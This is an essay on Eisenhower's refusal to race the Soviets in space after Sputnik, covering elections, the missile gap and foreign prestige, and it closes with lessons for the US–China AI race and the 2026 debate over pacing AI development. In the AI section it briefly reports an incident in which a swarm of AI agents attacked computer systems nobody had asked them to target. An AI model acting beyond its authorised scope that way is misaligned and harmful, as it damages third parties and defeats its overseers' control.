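If Sputnik lowered Eisenhower's approval by two points, it lowered his party's share of the vote by about 0.3 points. Even if worry about space and missiles also explains everything the formula does not, the total would be only about 2.1 points, roughly a third of the shortfall. By comparison, if real income had risen by $60, as it did before the 1962 midterms, instead of falling, the Republicans would have gained about 2.6 points.

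Tufte had only eight elections to study, and Eisenhower might have become more popular the following year without Sputnik. But even ten more points of approval would have been worth only 1.3 points of the vote. The unexplained part also includes the effects of causes unrelated to space. Several states had "right-to-work" measures on the ballot, which would have banned contracts requiring workers to join a union, and organised labour mobilised to defeat them. Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, had resigned in September over gifts from a businessman.

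Busch blames the Republican losses in the 1958 midterms on the recession, the right-to-work campaign and the age of the administration, and does not mention space. The U.S. Senate's *Mid-term Revolution* lists frustration over Soviet space and missile gains, along with scandal and the recession. The space issue probably lost the Republicans some votes, but they would have lost heavily anyway.

### Nixon's defeat and the charge of lost prestige

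Kennedy beat Nixon by 118,550 votes out of nearly 69 million, or less than 0.2 per cent, and by 303 electoral votes to 219, according to JFK Library's *Campaign of 1960*. An essay published by History News Network calls the missile gap decisive. It may have been, but *Stability and Change in 1960* (Converse, Campbell and colleagues, 1961) points out that in such a close election, anything that might have moved a few votes can be called "critical".

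Kennedy looked better than Nixon in the first televised debate, and he gained support among black voters after he telephoned Coretta Scott King while her husband was in jail. According to the JFK Library's *JFK and Religion*, his Catholicism helped him in several industrial states but was a significant factor in his losing Ohio, Kentucky, Florida and Tennessee. The Democrats lost 20 House seats on election day, so voters were not turning against Republicans everywhere.

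Nixon had to answer two charges. The missile gap was a claim about weapons, which better intelligence could eventually disprove. Kennedy also said the United States had lost prestige, and to answer that Nixon needed evidence of what foreigners thought. The US Information Agency had such evidence from a summer 1960 survey, but the administration refused to publish it. Nixon meanwhile insisted that American prestige was at an all-time high.

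Newspapers obtained the survey's results two weeks before the election. In a speech on 25 October, Kennedy accused Nixon of misleading the country and the administration of hiding facts that the Russians already knew (Kennedy, 1960, *Excerpts of Remarks by Senator John F. Kennedy*). He compared the withheld survey with the withheld Gaither report. In another speech, he read out the *New York Times* headline that people abroad considered the Soviet Union the mightiest power (Kennedy, 1960).

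Kennedy had a serious argument for caring about prestige. He said the balance of power did not depend on a popularity contest, but the United States needed other countries to stand with it, and they were more likely to do so if they expected it to win. Eisenhower had never fully answered this argument in public. When a reporter suggested in 1960 that prestige was a reason to speed up the space programme, he simply denied that the country's standing was in danger, as History News Network's *What Would Eisenhower Think of the U.S.-China Space Rivalry?* recounts.

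Space was only part of the charge. Kennedy mocked Nixon for telling Khrushchev that the Soviets might lead in rocket thrust but the Americans were ahead "in color television". But he spent more of the speech on the loss of the U-2, the failed Paris summit, the riots that had made Eisenhower cancel a visit to Tokyo, and Cuba. Some of the lost prestige therefore came from the secret reconnaissance that Eisenhower had put ahead of space firsts.

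TIME's *Who's Got the Button?* (1963) called prestige the most emotional issue of the 1960 campaign's closing weeks, and a "phony" one. It argued that many foreigners thought the Soviet Union was stronger partly because Democrats kept talking about a missile gap. If so, Kennedy was using the effects of the false missile-gap charge to support another false charge, about American prestige. After he became president, his officials refused to release their prestige polls.

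### What Congress added

Eisenhower limited how much Congress could add to the defence budget by asking for more money himself. The budget rose by about $2 billion after Sputnik, while the Gaither panel's most urgent proposals would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year. He offset part of the increase by cutting spending on urban development and hospitals, so some of the burden fell on people who relied on those programmes.

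Congress added several hundred million dollars to Eisenhower's defence requests in both 1958 and 1960, but each addition was only about 2 per cent. For fiscal 1961 it gave NASA exactly what he had asked for, including the extra money he requested early in 1960. Congress gave him less than he wanted on education. He had proposed a $1.6 billion programme that included 10,000 federal scholarships a year, and the House of Representatives replaced the scholarships with loans. Eisenhower did not mind, because he thought loans encouraged self-reliance.

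Eisenhower lost some control over how the government organised its space work. In early 1958 Democratic senators introduced bills to assign that work to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department, which pressed him to produce his own plan. Senator Lyndon Johnson then insisted on adding a space council to the NASA bill. Eisenhower thought the council unnecessary but accepted it in July to get the bill passed.

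The Democrats won far larger majorities in the 1958 elections and proposed more spending. Most of these proposals failed because Eisenhower opposed them and conservative Democrats often voted with the Republicans. Despite the political damage from Sputnik, Eisenhower kept control of the budget, and the budget for 1960 balanced.

### The reversal of 1961

Even after McNamara had found no missile gap, the new administration wanted more missiles. In March Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29 and to double Minuteman production capacity. Eisenhower had already planned for hundreds of missiles, but he had cared about keeping the number down. In 1955 he had wanted to stay below 1,000 missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, as well as 41 Polaris submarines.

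Kennedy did not scale the plans back when the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply in September 1961. He had campaigned on the need for more missiles, and the armed forces wanted them. He would have found it hard to announce that Eisenhower's programme had been large enough.

Kennedy moved more slowly on crewed flight. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the spacecraft to follow Mercury. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. According to History News Network, he privately admitted that he was "not that interested in space" but believed he had no choice because too much prestige was at stake.

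In 1957 Arthur Larson had urged Eisenhower to plan for two firsts, a person in orbit and a trip to the Moon. After another defeat, Kennedy concluded that the country had to win the largest contest available. In retirement, Eisenhower called the race to the Moon "nuts". By the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than $5 billion a year, over twice the $2.4 billion he had refused to support for 1970.

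This was the clearest domestic cost of Eisenhower's policy, though he could not have prevented all of it. He could not bind his successor, and Kennedy might have decided differently if Gagarin's flight had failed. A Republican victory might not have saved the policy either. After Sputnik, Nixon had privately urged Eisenhower to say that money was no object in competing with the Soviet Union, and as president Nixon would have faced the same pressure.

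Overwhelming public demand did not drive the reversal either. *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* finds that polls from the 1960s do not support the common belief that Americans embraced the lunar programme. Eisenhower failed more with other politicians than with the public. By 1960 neither of the men running to succeed him was defending his view that the country could safely come second in space.

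### Could he have persuaded the country?

In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine argues that Eisenhower's refusal to take hasty or extreme measures was "fully justified", but that he failed a crucial test of presidential leadership, "convincing the American people that all was well in the world".

Yanek Mieczkowski judges Eisenhower more favourably, arguing that most Americans did not panic and that "elite voices" in politics and the press created the crisis. Some of these people were sincerely afraid, while others saw that the president was vulnerable. Defence companies and scientists also saw a chance to get more government money. On this view, Eisenhower did not lose the public's confidence, because his critics were exaggerating its fears.

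The polls support Mieczkowski on the satellite and Divine on missiles. Most people needed little reassurance about Sputnik itself, but half the country wrongly thought the Soviet lead in rockets was a lead in weapons, and Eisenhower did not change their minds. Mieczkowski's point about elites is a weaker defense of Eisenhower than it first appears, because senators and newspaper editors helped decide what the next president would promise, and a leader who wanted his policy to survive had to persuade them too.

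Eisenhower did try to reassure the public. He gave a televised address on 7 November 1957 and a speech in Oklahoma City six days later, but a mild stroke on 25 November kept him from giving a third, planned for Cleveland. Wagner thinks he had already missed his best chance at the press conference of 9 October, where he scattered his reassurances among long answers about the history of the satellite budget. He could have started with a simpler defence. American spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and even von Braun, who had wanted to launch the first satellite, said the country had lost its time between 1945 and 1951, under Truman.

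His officials made the task harder by sounding dismissive. Adams said the administration had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game". Nixon thought this was "wrong in substance and disastrous in terms of public opinion", and said in a speech that it would be a great mistake to treat Sputnik as a stunt. Eisenhower could have followed Nixon's example without spending more, by admitting that the launch was an important achievement and explaining why it did not make the country less safe. He said this in November, but by then people had heard a month of jokes and denials.

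Eisenhower also created an expectation that he could not meet. On 9 October, against his own advice not to brag in advance, he told reporters that the United States would launch a test satellite in December. The engineers had planned a series of test flights before seriously attempting to reach orbit, but after Sputnik 2 the public saw the December test as the American reply. The rocket rose about four feet and exploded on television.

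Disclosing the U-2 flights would have been riskier. Allen Dulles advised Eisenhower to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height. This probably would not have silenced Eisenhower's critics, though Wagner believes it would have. When the Soviets exposed the flights in 1960, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop replied that the U-2 had photographed too little of the country to settle how large the Soviet force was. Eisenhower would have given up the flights, and the argument would have continued. He might have done better to privately show a few leading Democrats, such as Johnson and Symington, how weak the evidence for a large Soviet force was. But the Gaither leak gave him reason to fear that they or their staff would talk.

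An earlier satellite was the best remedy, and it would have cost very little. In 1954 von Braun had asked for $100,000 to start work on one, warning of "a blow to U.S. prestige" if another country went first. Eisenhower later conceded that "it would have been easier, in hindsight" to use the Army's Redstone from the beginning. If the United States had launched a satellite in early 1957, the public would have seen each side win some contests, even if the Soviets had followed with the much heavier Sputnik 2 and later with Gagarin. Eisenhower could have argued more convincingly that the country did not need to win them all. The satellite would not have hidden the Soviet missile test that August or stopped Khrushchev from boasting.

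## Did the refusal cost the United States standing abroad?

Sputnik greatly raised the Soviet Union's standing abroad, and Eisenhower's refusal to race probably helped the Soviets keep some of that gain. By 1960 many people in friendly countries thought the Soviet Union was the stronger military power. Governments that acted differently as a result are much harder to find. No ally left NATO, and Western troops stayed in Berlin. People who admired Soviet rockets did not necessarily want their country to side with Moscow.

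### What the US Information Agency found

The U.S. Information Agency finished its first assessment, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch. The report concluded that many people now accepted Soviet claims to lead in science and technology, and that Soviet propaganda in general had become more credible. It also found that America's allies were worried about the military balance and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. Near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious, according to the report. Some of the damage abroad therefore came from the reaction at home, which Eisenhower was trying to calm.

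That was an informal review of first reactions. The agency looked again in July 1959, after both countries had launched several satellites and probes. Before Sputnik, most people abroad had thought the Soviet Union was far from challenging the United States in science, technology or industrial power. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) called the change in this belief Sputnik's "most significant and enduring result". American satellites had since restored confidence in American science, but people no longer thought the Soviet Union was far behind. They saw the space race as "neck-and-neck" and expected the lead to change hands.

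| Area | Who was ahead in space? | Wider opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Soviet Union, for now | United States ahead in science and technology overall |
| Latin America | About equal | United States had regained much of its lost prestige |
| Japan | Increasingly seen as equal | American work better in quality, Soviet work greater in quantity |
| Southeast Asia | Close to a toss-up | Growing fear of being drawn into a war |
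| Africa | Probably about equal | Some thought the balance of power had shifted to the East |
| India | Soviet Union | Soviet Union the world's scientific leader |
| Afghanistan and Pakistan | Soviet Union | Unclear |
| Greece | Probably the Soviet Union | United States ahead in science overall |
| Turkey | United States, according to public comment | United States ahead in science overall |

The analysts wrote mainly about press coverage and general opinion, and the only survey they cited was of students at Ankara University. Most of those students put the Soviet Union ahead in space science, while Turkish commentators declared that the United States had overtaken it. The analysts suspected that people in countries that relied on American protection were reassuring themselves. They added that wishful thinking and political sympathy influenced estimates in many places (full text reproduced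 in Nebraska Studies, *Reporting the Space Race*).

They also found that western Europeans widely blamed the Soviet lead on the American government's refusal to run a crash programme. Europeans minded because their own security depended heavily on American strength. This is the best evidence that the refusal itself damaged American standing abroad, beyond the damage from losing the first contest.

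By 1960 opinion about military strength seemed to be moving against the United States. In the CIA's *Indications of Shifting Free World View of Power Balance* (1960), an official reported signs that people outside the communist bloc no longer considered the United States "incomparably the world's strongest power". He called the evidence "by no means conclusive" and said the CIA was asking the US Information Agency for its polls.

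The survey that newspapers obtained that October, and that Kennedy used against Nixon, had similar findings. The Michigan Daily (1960) carried Associated Press reports that people in ten friendly countries in Europe and Asia strongly believed the Soviet Union was the leading military power and thought it might pull further ahead over the next ten years. The reports gave no percentages or sample sizes. Eisenhower's press secretary dismissed the document as "an internal, low level staff paper", but George Allen, the director of the US Information Agency, would not contradict it. According to a speech text in the Ford Library, a White House aide asked Allen to announce that his polls showed American prestige at a record high, and he refused.

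### Admiring a country and siding with it

Prestige combined several opinions that could change separately, although Kennedy and Nixon argued about it as if it were a single quantity. Someone could believe the Soviet Union was ahead in space and still want their country to stay in NATO. After the failed Paris summit, pollsters asked people in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy to compare the two powers in space flight, science, military strength and living standards, and asked separately which side their own country should take.

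TIME pointed out that most of the polls in the campaign dispute had measured only one of these opinions, the "prestige of power", meaning which country seemed stronger militarily. The belief that the Soviet Union was stronger was badly mistaken, as was the American belief in a missile gap.

Soviet space achievements contributed to the mistaken belief abroad that the Soviet Union was ahead militarily. Analysts found in July 1959 that people everywhere tended to equate success in space with military power. Eisenhower had created NASA partly to keep the two separate in the public mind, but he had not succeeded abroad. Still, Khrushchev's boasts and American talk of a missile gap would have given foreigners the same impression even if the satellites had been American.

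Goodwill towards a country depended much more on how it behaved than on how its science looked. A report published by the National Security Archive gives the results of surveys in western Europe late in 1956, after Soviet troops had crushed the uprising in Hungary. The percentage of people with a good opinion of the Soviet Union minus the percentage with a bad one fell to record lows, with the largest drop in Britain, although nothing had happened to make Soviet science look worse.

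The U.S. Information Agency conceded in *The Post-Sputnik Posture of the United States and the Free World*, a circular to its posts abroad, that Sputnik had reduced confidence in American leadership. But the agency thought people in many areas were already less concerned with who was ahead in the arms race than with "the prospects now for war or peace". It told the posts to present the United States as strong and to avoid any hint of belligerence. Eisenhower had reasoned similarly when he limited the U-2 flights to protect his reputation for peacefulness.

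### The official case for prestige

Officials made their fullest case for taking prestige seriously in a draft policy for the National Security Council meeting of 29 December 1959. They thought the Soviet Union's most important gain from space was credibility. People who had once doubted Soviet statements now tended to accept even the "baldest propaganda claims", in the United States as well as abroad. Moscow was using this credibility to argue that communism produced results quickly and that the world balance had shifted in its favour. It also claimed that the communist countries' huge armies now had weapons as advanced as the West's.

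The drafters warned that the United States might come to seem "second best" because they expected the world to judge it by whether it could match the weight of Soviet payloads. They thought that failure would add to Soviet prestige and credibility and reduce America's. Larson had predicted this kind of cumulative loss in October 1957. The drafters were gloomier than the US Information Agency had been in July, perhaps because Soviet probes had since struck the Moon and photographed its far side.

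The drafters were right about credibility, since even CIA analysts had believed Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing ICBMs. The warning about becoming "second best" was a forecast of what people would think. To show that such opinions would harm the United States, officials also needed to show that governments would act on them.

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* reviewed the events of 1957 and reported that Soviet and Chinese influence had continued to rise in parts of Asia and the Middle East. It attributed this largely to growing respect for the two countries' "power and policies". Sputnik and the publicised American failures had also led people to examine American guarantees more closely. But Soviet influence in the Middle East was already growing before Sputnik, helped by arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and the British and French attack on Suez in 1956.

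The administration publicly conceded some of the damage. Glennan, the head of NASA, said in a 1960 broadcast that there was "no denying" that Soviet successes had "hit our prestige hard" (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *NASA Administrator T. Keith Glennan Discusses NASA and U.S. Space Exploration*, 1960). He was franker than Nixon, who claimed that American prestige was at an all-time high.

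Goldhamer, a former RAND analyst, gave a more general reason to care about such beliefs, even false ones. He studied how *The Economist* and *Le Monde* described the strategic balance between 1948 and 1973, and thought it evident that the views of allies, neutrals and opponents mattered, because a government can use other people's beliefs about its strength to deter or intimidate them. Khrushchev tried to do this several times.

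### Rocket threats over Turkey and Berlin

In October 1957, days after Sputnik, Khrushchev accused Turkey of planning to attack Syria and warned that rockets might fly if a war began. Turkey, a NATO member, did not back down, and Khrushchev dropped the matter at the end of the month. Oliveri reported from Washington in *Republican Prestige Falling In U.S* that this "rocket rattling" had startled the Western nations out of their domestic concerns and revived the alliance.

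Berlin was a more serious test. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had been there since 1945. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the three powers six months to turn it into a demilitarised "free city", or he would give East Germany control of the access routes. The following June he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that Western tanks sent to Berlin would burn and that Soviet rockets would fly.

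Khrushchev also used the Soviet lead in space more politely. A Soviet probe struck the Moon just before he visited the United States in September 1959, and he gave Eisenhower a copy of the emblems it had carried.

Khrushchev gained several meetings from the Berlin crisis: a conference of foreign ministers in Geneva, the visit to the United States and the Paris summit. At Geneva the Western powers offered small limits on their garrisons and on propaganda from the city, but refused to leave. Khrushchev let his deadline for their withdrawal pass in May 1959. He renewed the demand to Kennedy in June 1961, after Gagarin's flight, and that August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. Western troops remained in the city until after the Cold War.

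Soviet prestige in space probably does not explain even the concessions that Khrushchev won. West Berlin was vulnerable because communist forces surrounded it. The Soviet Union had blockaded it in 1948, when the Soviets had neither an atomic bomb nor a satellite. Khrushchev also had pressing local reasons to act, since large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin.

Belief in Soviet missiles made Khrushchev's threats more frightening. An earlier American satellite might have weakened that belief a little, but good intelligence was a better way to counter it. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. His confidence came from new satellite photographs. Eisenhower's decision to put reconnaissance ahead of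 prestige therefore helped expose Khrushchev's bluff, although only after Eisenhower had left office.

### What allies and neutral states did

Sputnik at first drew the main allies closer to Washington. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, flew there to meet Eisenhower within weeks of the launch. TIME wrote that NATO must now grow stronger or decay. In December 1957 the alliance's leaders agreed in principle to base American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and Britain, Italy and Turkey later accepted them. Norway and Denmark declined, but they already refused foreign bases in peacetime.

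France is the ally most likely to have lost faith in the United States. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, doubted that the United States would risk its own destruction to defend Europe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Putting the first person in orbit could not have removed that doubt. De Gaulle also wanted a French nuclear force, but French work on a bomb had begun years before Sputnik.

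Kennedy and Nixon both suggested votes at the United Nations as a measure of prestige, but each cited a vote that supported his own case. In the Miller Center's *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York* (1960), Kennedy pointed out that only two African members, Liberia and South Africa, had supported the United States on keeping communist China out, and that more Asian countries had voted against the American position than for it. Nixon replied that more countries had voted to condemn Soviet actions in Hungary than in the previous year.

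Kennedy's own criticisms explain the African votes better than space does. He said the United States had no diplomats in six African member states and gave the continent less than 5 per cent of its technical assistance. A Soviet ambassador arrived in Guinea the day it became independent, while the United States took two months to recognise the country and nearly eight to send an ambassador. Eisenhower could have corrected these problems for much less than the cost of a rocket.

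India is a more useful comparison, because the US Information Agency thought Soviet successes had "decisively implanted" the view there that the Soviet Union led the world in science. India nevertheless stayed non-aligned and took aid from both sides, which suggests that its leaders could respect Soviet science without following Soviet policy. Huge crowds welcomed Eisenhower in Delhi in December 1959, and in May 1960 India signed a very large agreement for American grain. India was also quarrelling with China over their border, which gave it another reason to want good relations with Washington.

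### Does prestige bring anything?

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that governments greatly overestimate the value of prestige. Leaders cannot observe how much other countries respect them, so they treat their own pride or shame as evidence that their prestige has risen or fallen. Foreign observers explain events in ways that suit themselves and rarely defer to a country because of its successes. Mercer's main case is the South African War of 1899–1902, which British leaders fought partly for prestige.

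Some of the evidence after Sputnik fits Mercer's argument well. Washington was humiliated and assumed that the rest of the world felt the same way. Turkish commentators, who needed a strong America, found reasons to believe that it was strong. But foreigners did change their minds about Soviet science and power, and the change lasted for years. Mercer is more persuasive about the effects of such beliefs. Turkey, India and the Western powers in Berlin showed little sign of deferring to the Soviet Union because of its rockets, which supports Eisenhower's judgement that achieving a first in space was worth little.

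In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon argue that a dominant state invests in costly symbols when it is anxious about the legitimacy of its position and when others treat success in the relevant field as a sign of leadership. They compare the Apollo Moon programme with the large fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century.

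This helps explain why losing mattered so much to the United States, which had taken its lead in technology for granted. It also suggests an objection to Eisenhower's refusal. If American leadership depended partly on other countries regarding the United States as the natural leader, repeated defeats could have weakened it slowly, long before any ally changed sides. Eisenhower left office little more than three years after Sputnik, so the absence of defections by January 1961 cannot rule this out. But Musgrave and Nexon's explanation of why states spend money on prestige does not show that the results are worth the money.

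*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 analysis in which Joslyn Barnhart used the space race to show that prestige can drive technological competition between states. This finding makes it less surprising that Kennedy abandoned Eisenhower's policy, but a government can compete hard for prestige and still gain little from winning.

The Moon landing of July 1969 provided a rare chance to measure the gain in prestige. American pollsters questioned people in Britain, France, India, Japan, the Philippines and Venezuela immediately before and after the flight. The U.S. Information Agency's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* shows that American standing in science and space rose considerably. Opinion of American military strength rose slightly in Britain, France and Japan, and moderately in Manila. General opinion of the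 United States improved considerably in France but hardly at all in Britain, Japan or the Philippines.

By spending about $25 billion, the United States had recovered the reputation in space that it lost in 1957 and gained some extra respect for its military strength. In most of the countries where the agency reported on general goodwill, the United States gained very little of it. The second round of polling took place right after the landing, when enthusiasm was probably highest. But the polls cannot show how much standing the United States would have lost if a Soviet crew had landed first.

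## What do people draw from this episode for AI development?

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the years after Sputnik. Some compare American fear of Chinese AI to the missile gap and warn against racing a rival whose strength and aims nobody has checked. Others compare Chinese AI to Sputnik and urge the United States to speed up. The argument became urgent in autumn 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development and critics replied that China would overtake the United States.

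Eisenhower's reasoning is a good argument against spending heavily just to top a ranking of AI models. But it does not show that a country can safely come second in a technology that might change the military balance, because Eisenhower gave missiles the highest priority.

### Checking that a race exists

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued that nobody should call for a sprint to build a dangerous technology without being highly confident that a rival is sprinting too. His examples were the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the German government decided against a large programme in June 1942. Belfield worried that well-meaning AI experts would make the same mistake about China and persuade the American government to pay for a crash project.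 If China was not sprinting, the project would mainly bring the technology forward before anyone knew how to make it safe.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* makes a similar case, though it accepts that some sprints are justified. It relies on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had believed in the missile gap.

The article's claim that the false alarm "hastened the advent of ICBMs" is harder to defend, because Eisenhower had given the ICBM the highest priority two years before Sputnik. Belief in a missile gap probably did more to increase the number of American missiles than to speed up the arrival of the first ones.

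A common reply to Belfield is that he relies on hindsight. In 1942 American scientists could not rule out a German bomb, and by late 1957 the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the United States had a successful one. People in that position have to weigh the harm of racing needlessly against the harm of losing a real race. Kennedy reasoned this way when he asked the Senate to err on the side of security. The Bulletin's article partly agrees, saying that the atomic scientists were "surely right" to support the sprint given what they knew in 1942.

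The reply is a fair defence of the people who started these projects, but not of those who carried on once the facts were known. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and hardly any of his colleagues followed him. Kennedy kept his missile plans after the estimate of Soviet forces fell sharply. Belfield's rule is therefore more useful if governments apply it throughout a project, not only at the beginning.

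But the rule would not have settled Eisenhower's decision about space. The Soviet Union really was competing, and Eisenhower declined to race because he thought the prize was small. Anyone who applies his example to AI needs to ask what winning is worth as well as whether China is racing.

### The "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The phrase suggests that the United States has been complacent and must now hurry. In the *New York Sun*, former House speaker Newt Gingrich similarly warned that falling behind China could threaten national security and weaken the economy (*America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race*, 2026).

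In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) says that the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear arms race and that the danger of falling behind is far more severe. His worst case is that Americans panic and "hit the brakes".

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misread China's capabilities.

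The history of Sputnik does little to support a general call to hurry. The launch was good evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but many Americans wrongly inferred that they also led in deployed missiles. Similarly, a strong Chinese model is evidence of Chinese engineers' skill, but not of how many such models China can run or what its armed forces can do with them.

### How far behind is China?

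Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The comparison is often a rough guide to the US–China gap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days since that model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The figure therefore depends on the date of measurement, and it drops whenever a better open-weight model appears.

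Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. A speaker on Stanford FSI's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* gave a longer gap than either.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model and the closed models | 93 days |
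| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model and the closed models | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI | Open and closed models, by combined test scores | About 4 months |
| Stanford FSI | Models trained on a stronger model's answers, and the leaders | 6 to 9 months |

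These figures measure different things, so they do not show a gap shrinking from nine months to three. Even one fixed set of tests can mislead over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design each test around what models of that period can and cannot do.

Raschka's estimate also leaves out unreleased models from both countries, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed for The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says that outsiders know little about China's unreleased models, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

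Test scores also don't measure the supply of advanced chips, the number of people using a model or its military value. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes part of the difference to choice, saying that industry constraints and government policy are pushing Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, a country could be behind on Raschka's index while leading in the contest it cares about most.

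### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave two reasons for slowing down AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026 because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe.

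In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

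In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Unlike Eisenhower, who was prepared to come second in space, Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead in AI while slowing down. He supports limits on advanced chip exports to China as well as talks with Beijing.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. It wanted the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how long a company will wait by itself while its rivals are free to continue.

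Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long the waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their model of how AI research might speed up, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

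### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. He had also objected to the companies' earlier appeals, telling CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

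Anthropic's delay shows that Sacks was partly right, since the company did not need permission. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei wrote in September that, because of legal obstacles, companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination.

The charge of capture is more plausible for some of the proposals than for others. A large company can pay for audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one, so those rules might protect Anthropic from new competitors, but a waiting period hurts the company with the best new model most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's warning about commercial competition but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He therefore objects to letting the industry police itself, which supports public control of the pace rather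 than going faster.

Eisenhower had the same kind of worry about the arms industry in his farewell address, but those companies profited from building more weapons. In 2026 some of the companies that profit from AI were asking for limits on it, and Sacks, an adviser to the president, was resisting. In 1957 the president's critics had demanded speed, and Eisenhower urged calm because he opposed a race. Sacks also told people not to panic, but he was arguing against slowing down.

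Restraint was politically difficult in both periods. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says the companies' warnings ran into "political intransigence" in Washington. Eisenhower could at least decide what the government would spend on space, whereas Amodei controls one company and has to persuade Congress to bind the others.

### Prestige or power?

Eisenhower thought Sputnik added almost nothing to Soviet military power beyond what the rocket that launched it already provided. Many writers think AI is different. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could let one country disarm another without suffering a devastating reply. Falling behind would be dangerous if AI could defeat the weapons that each side keeps for retaliation.

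Eisenhower would have recognised this concern, which was why he wanted Polaris submarines and underground missiles. By his own test, AI that threatened those forces would deserve the urgency he gave to missiles, although he might have responded by protecting the forces as well as by building more AI. A country would not need the world's best model to protect its forces.

It is much less clear that a small lead brings such power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little to armed forces because they take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage.

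Unlike Sputnik, AI also has economic value. A company with the best model can sell it, and a country whose businesses use it well may grow richer. But a country can gain from using AI without building the leading model, and it does not lose those gains when another country uses AI too. Governments and companies still compete for prestige, since both advertise their places in the rankings. Eisenhower's argument applies best to spending meant mainly to raise those rankings.

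### States or firms?

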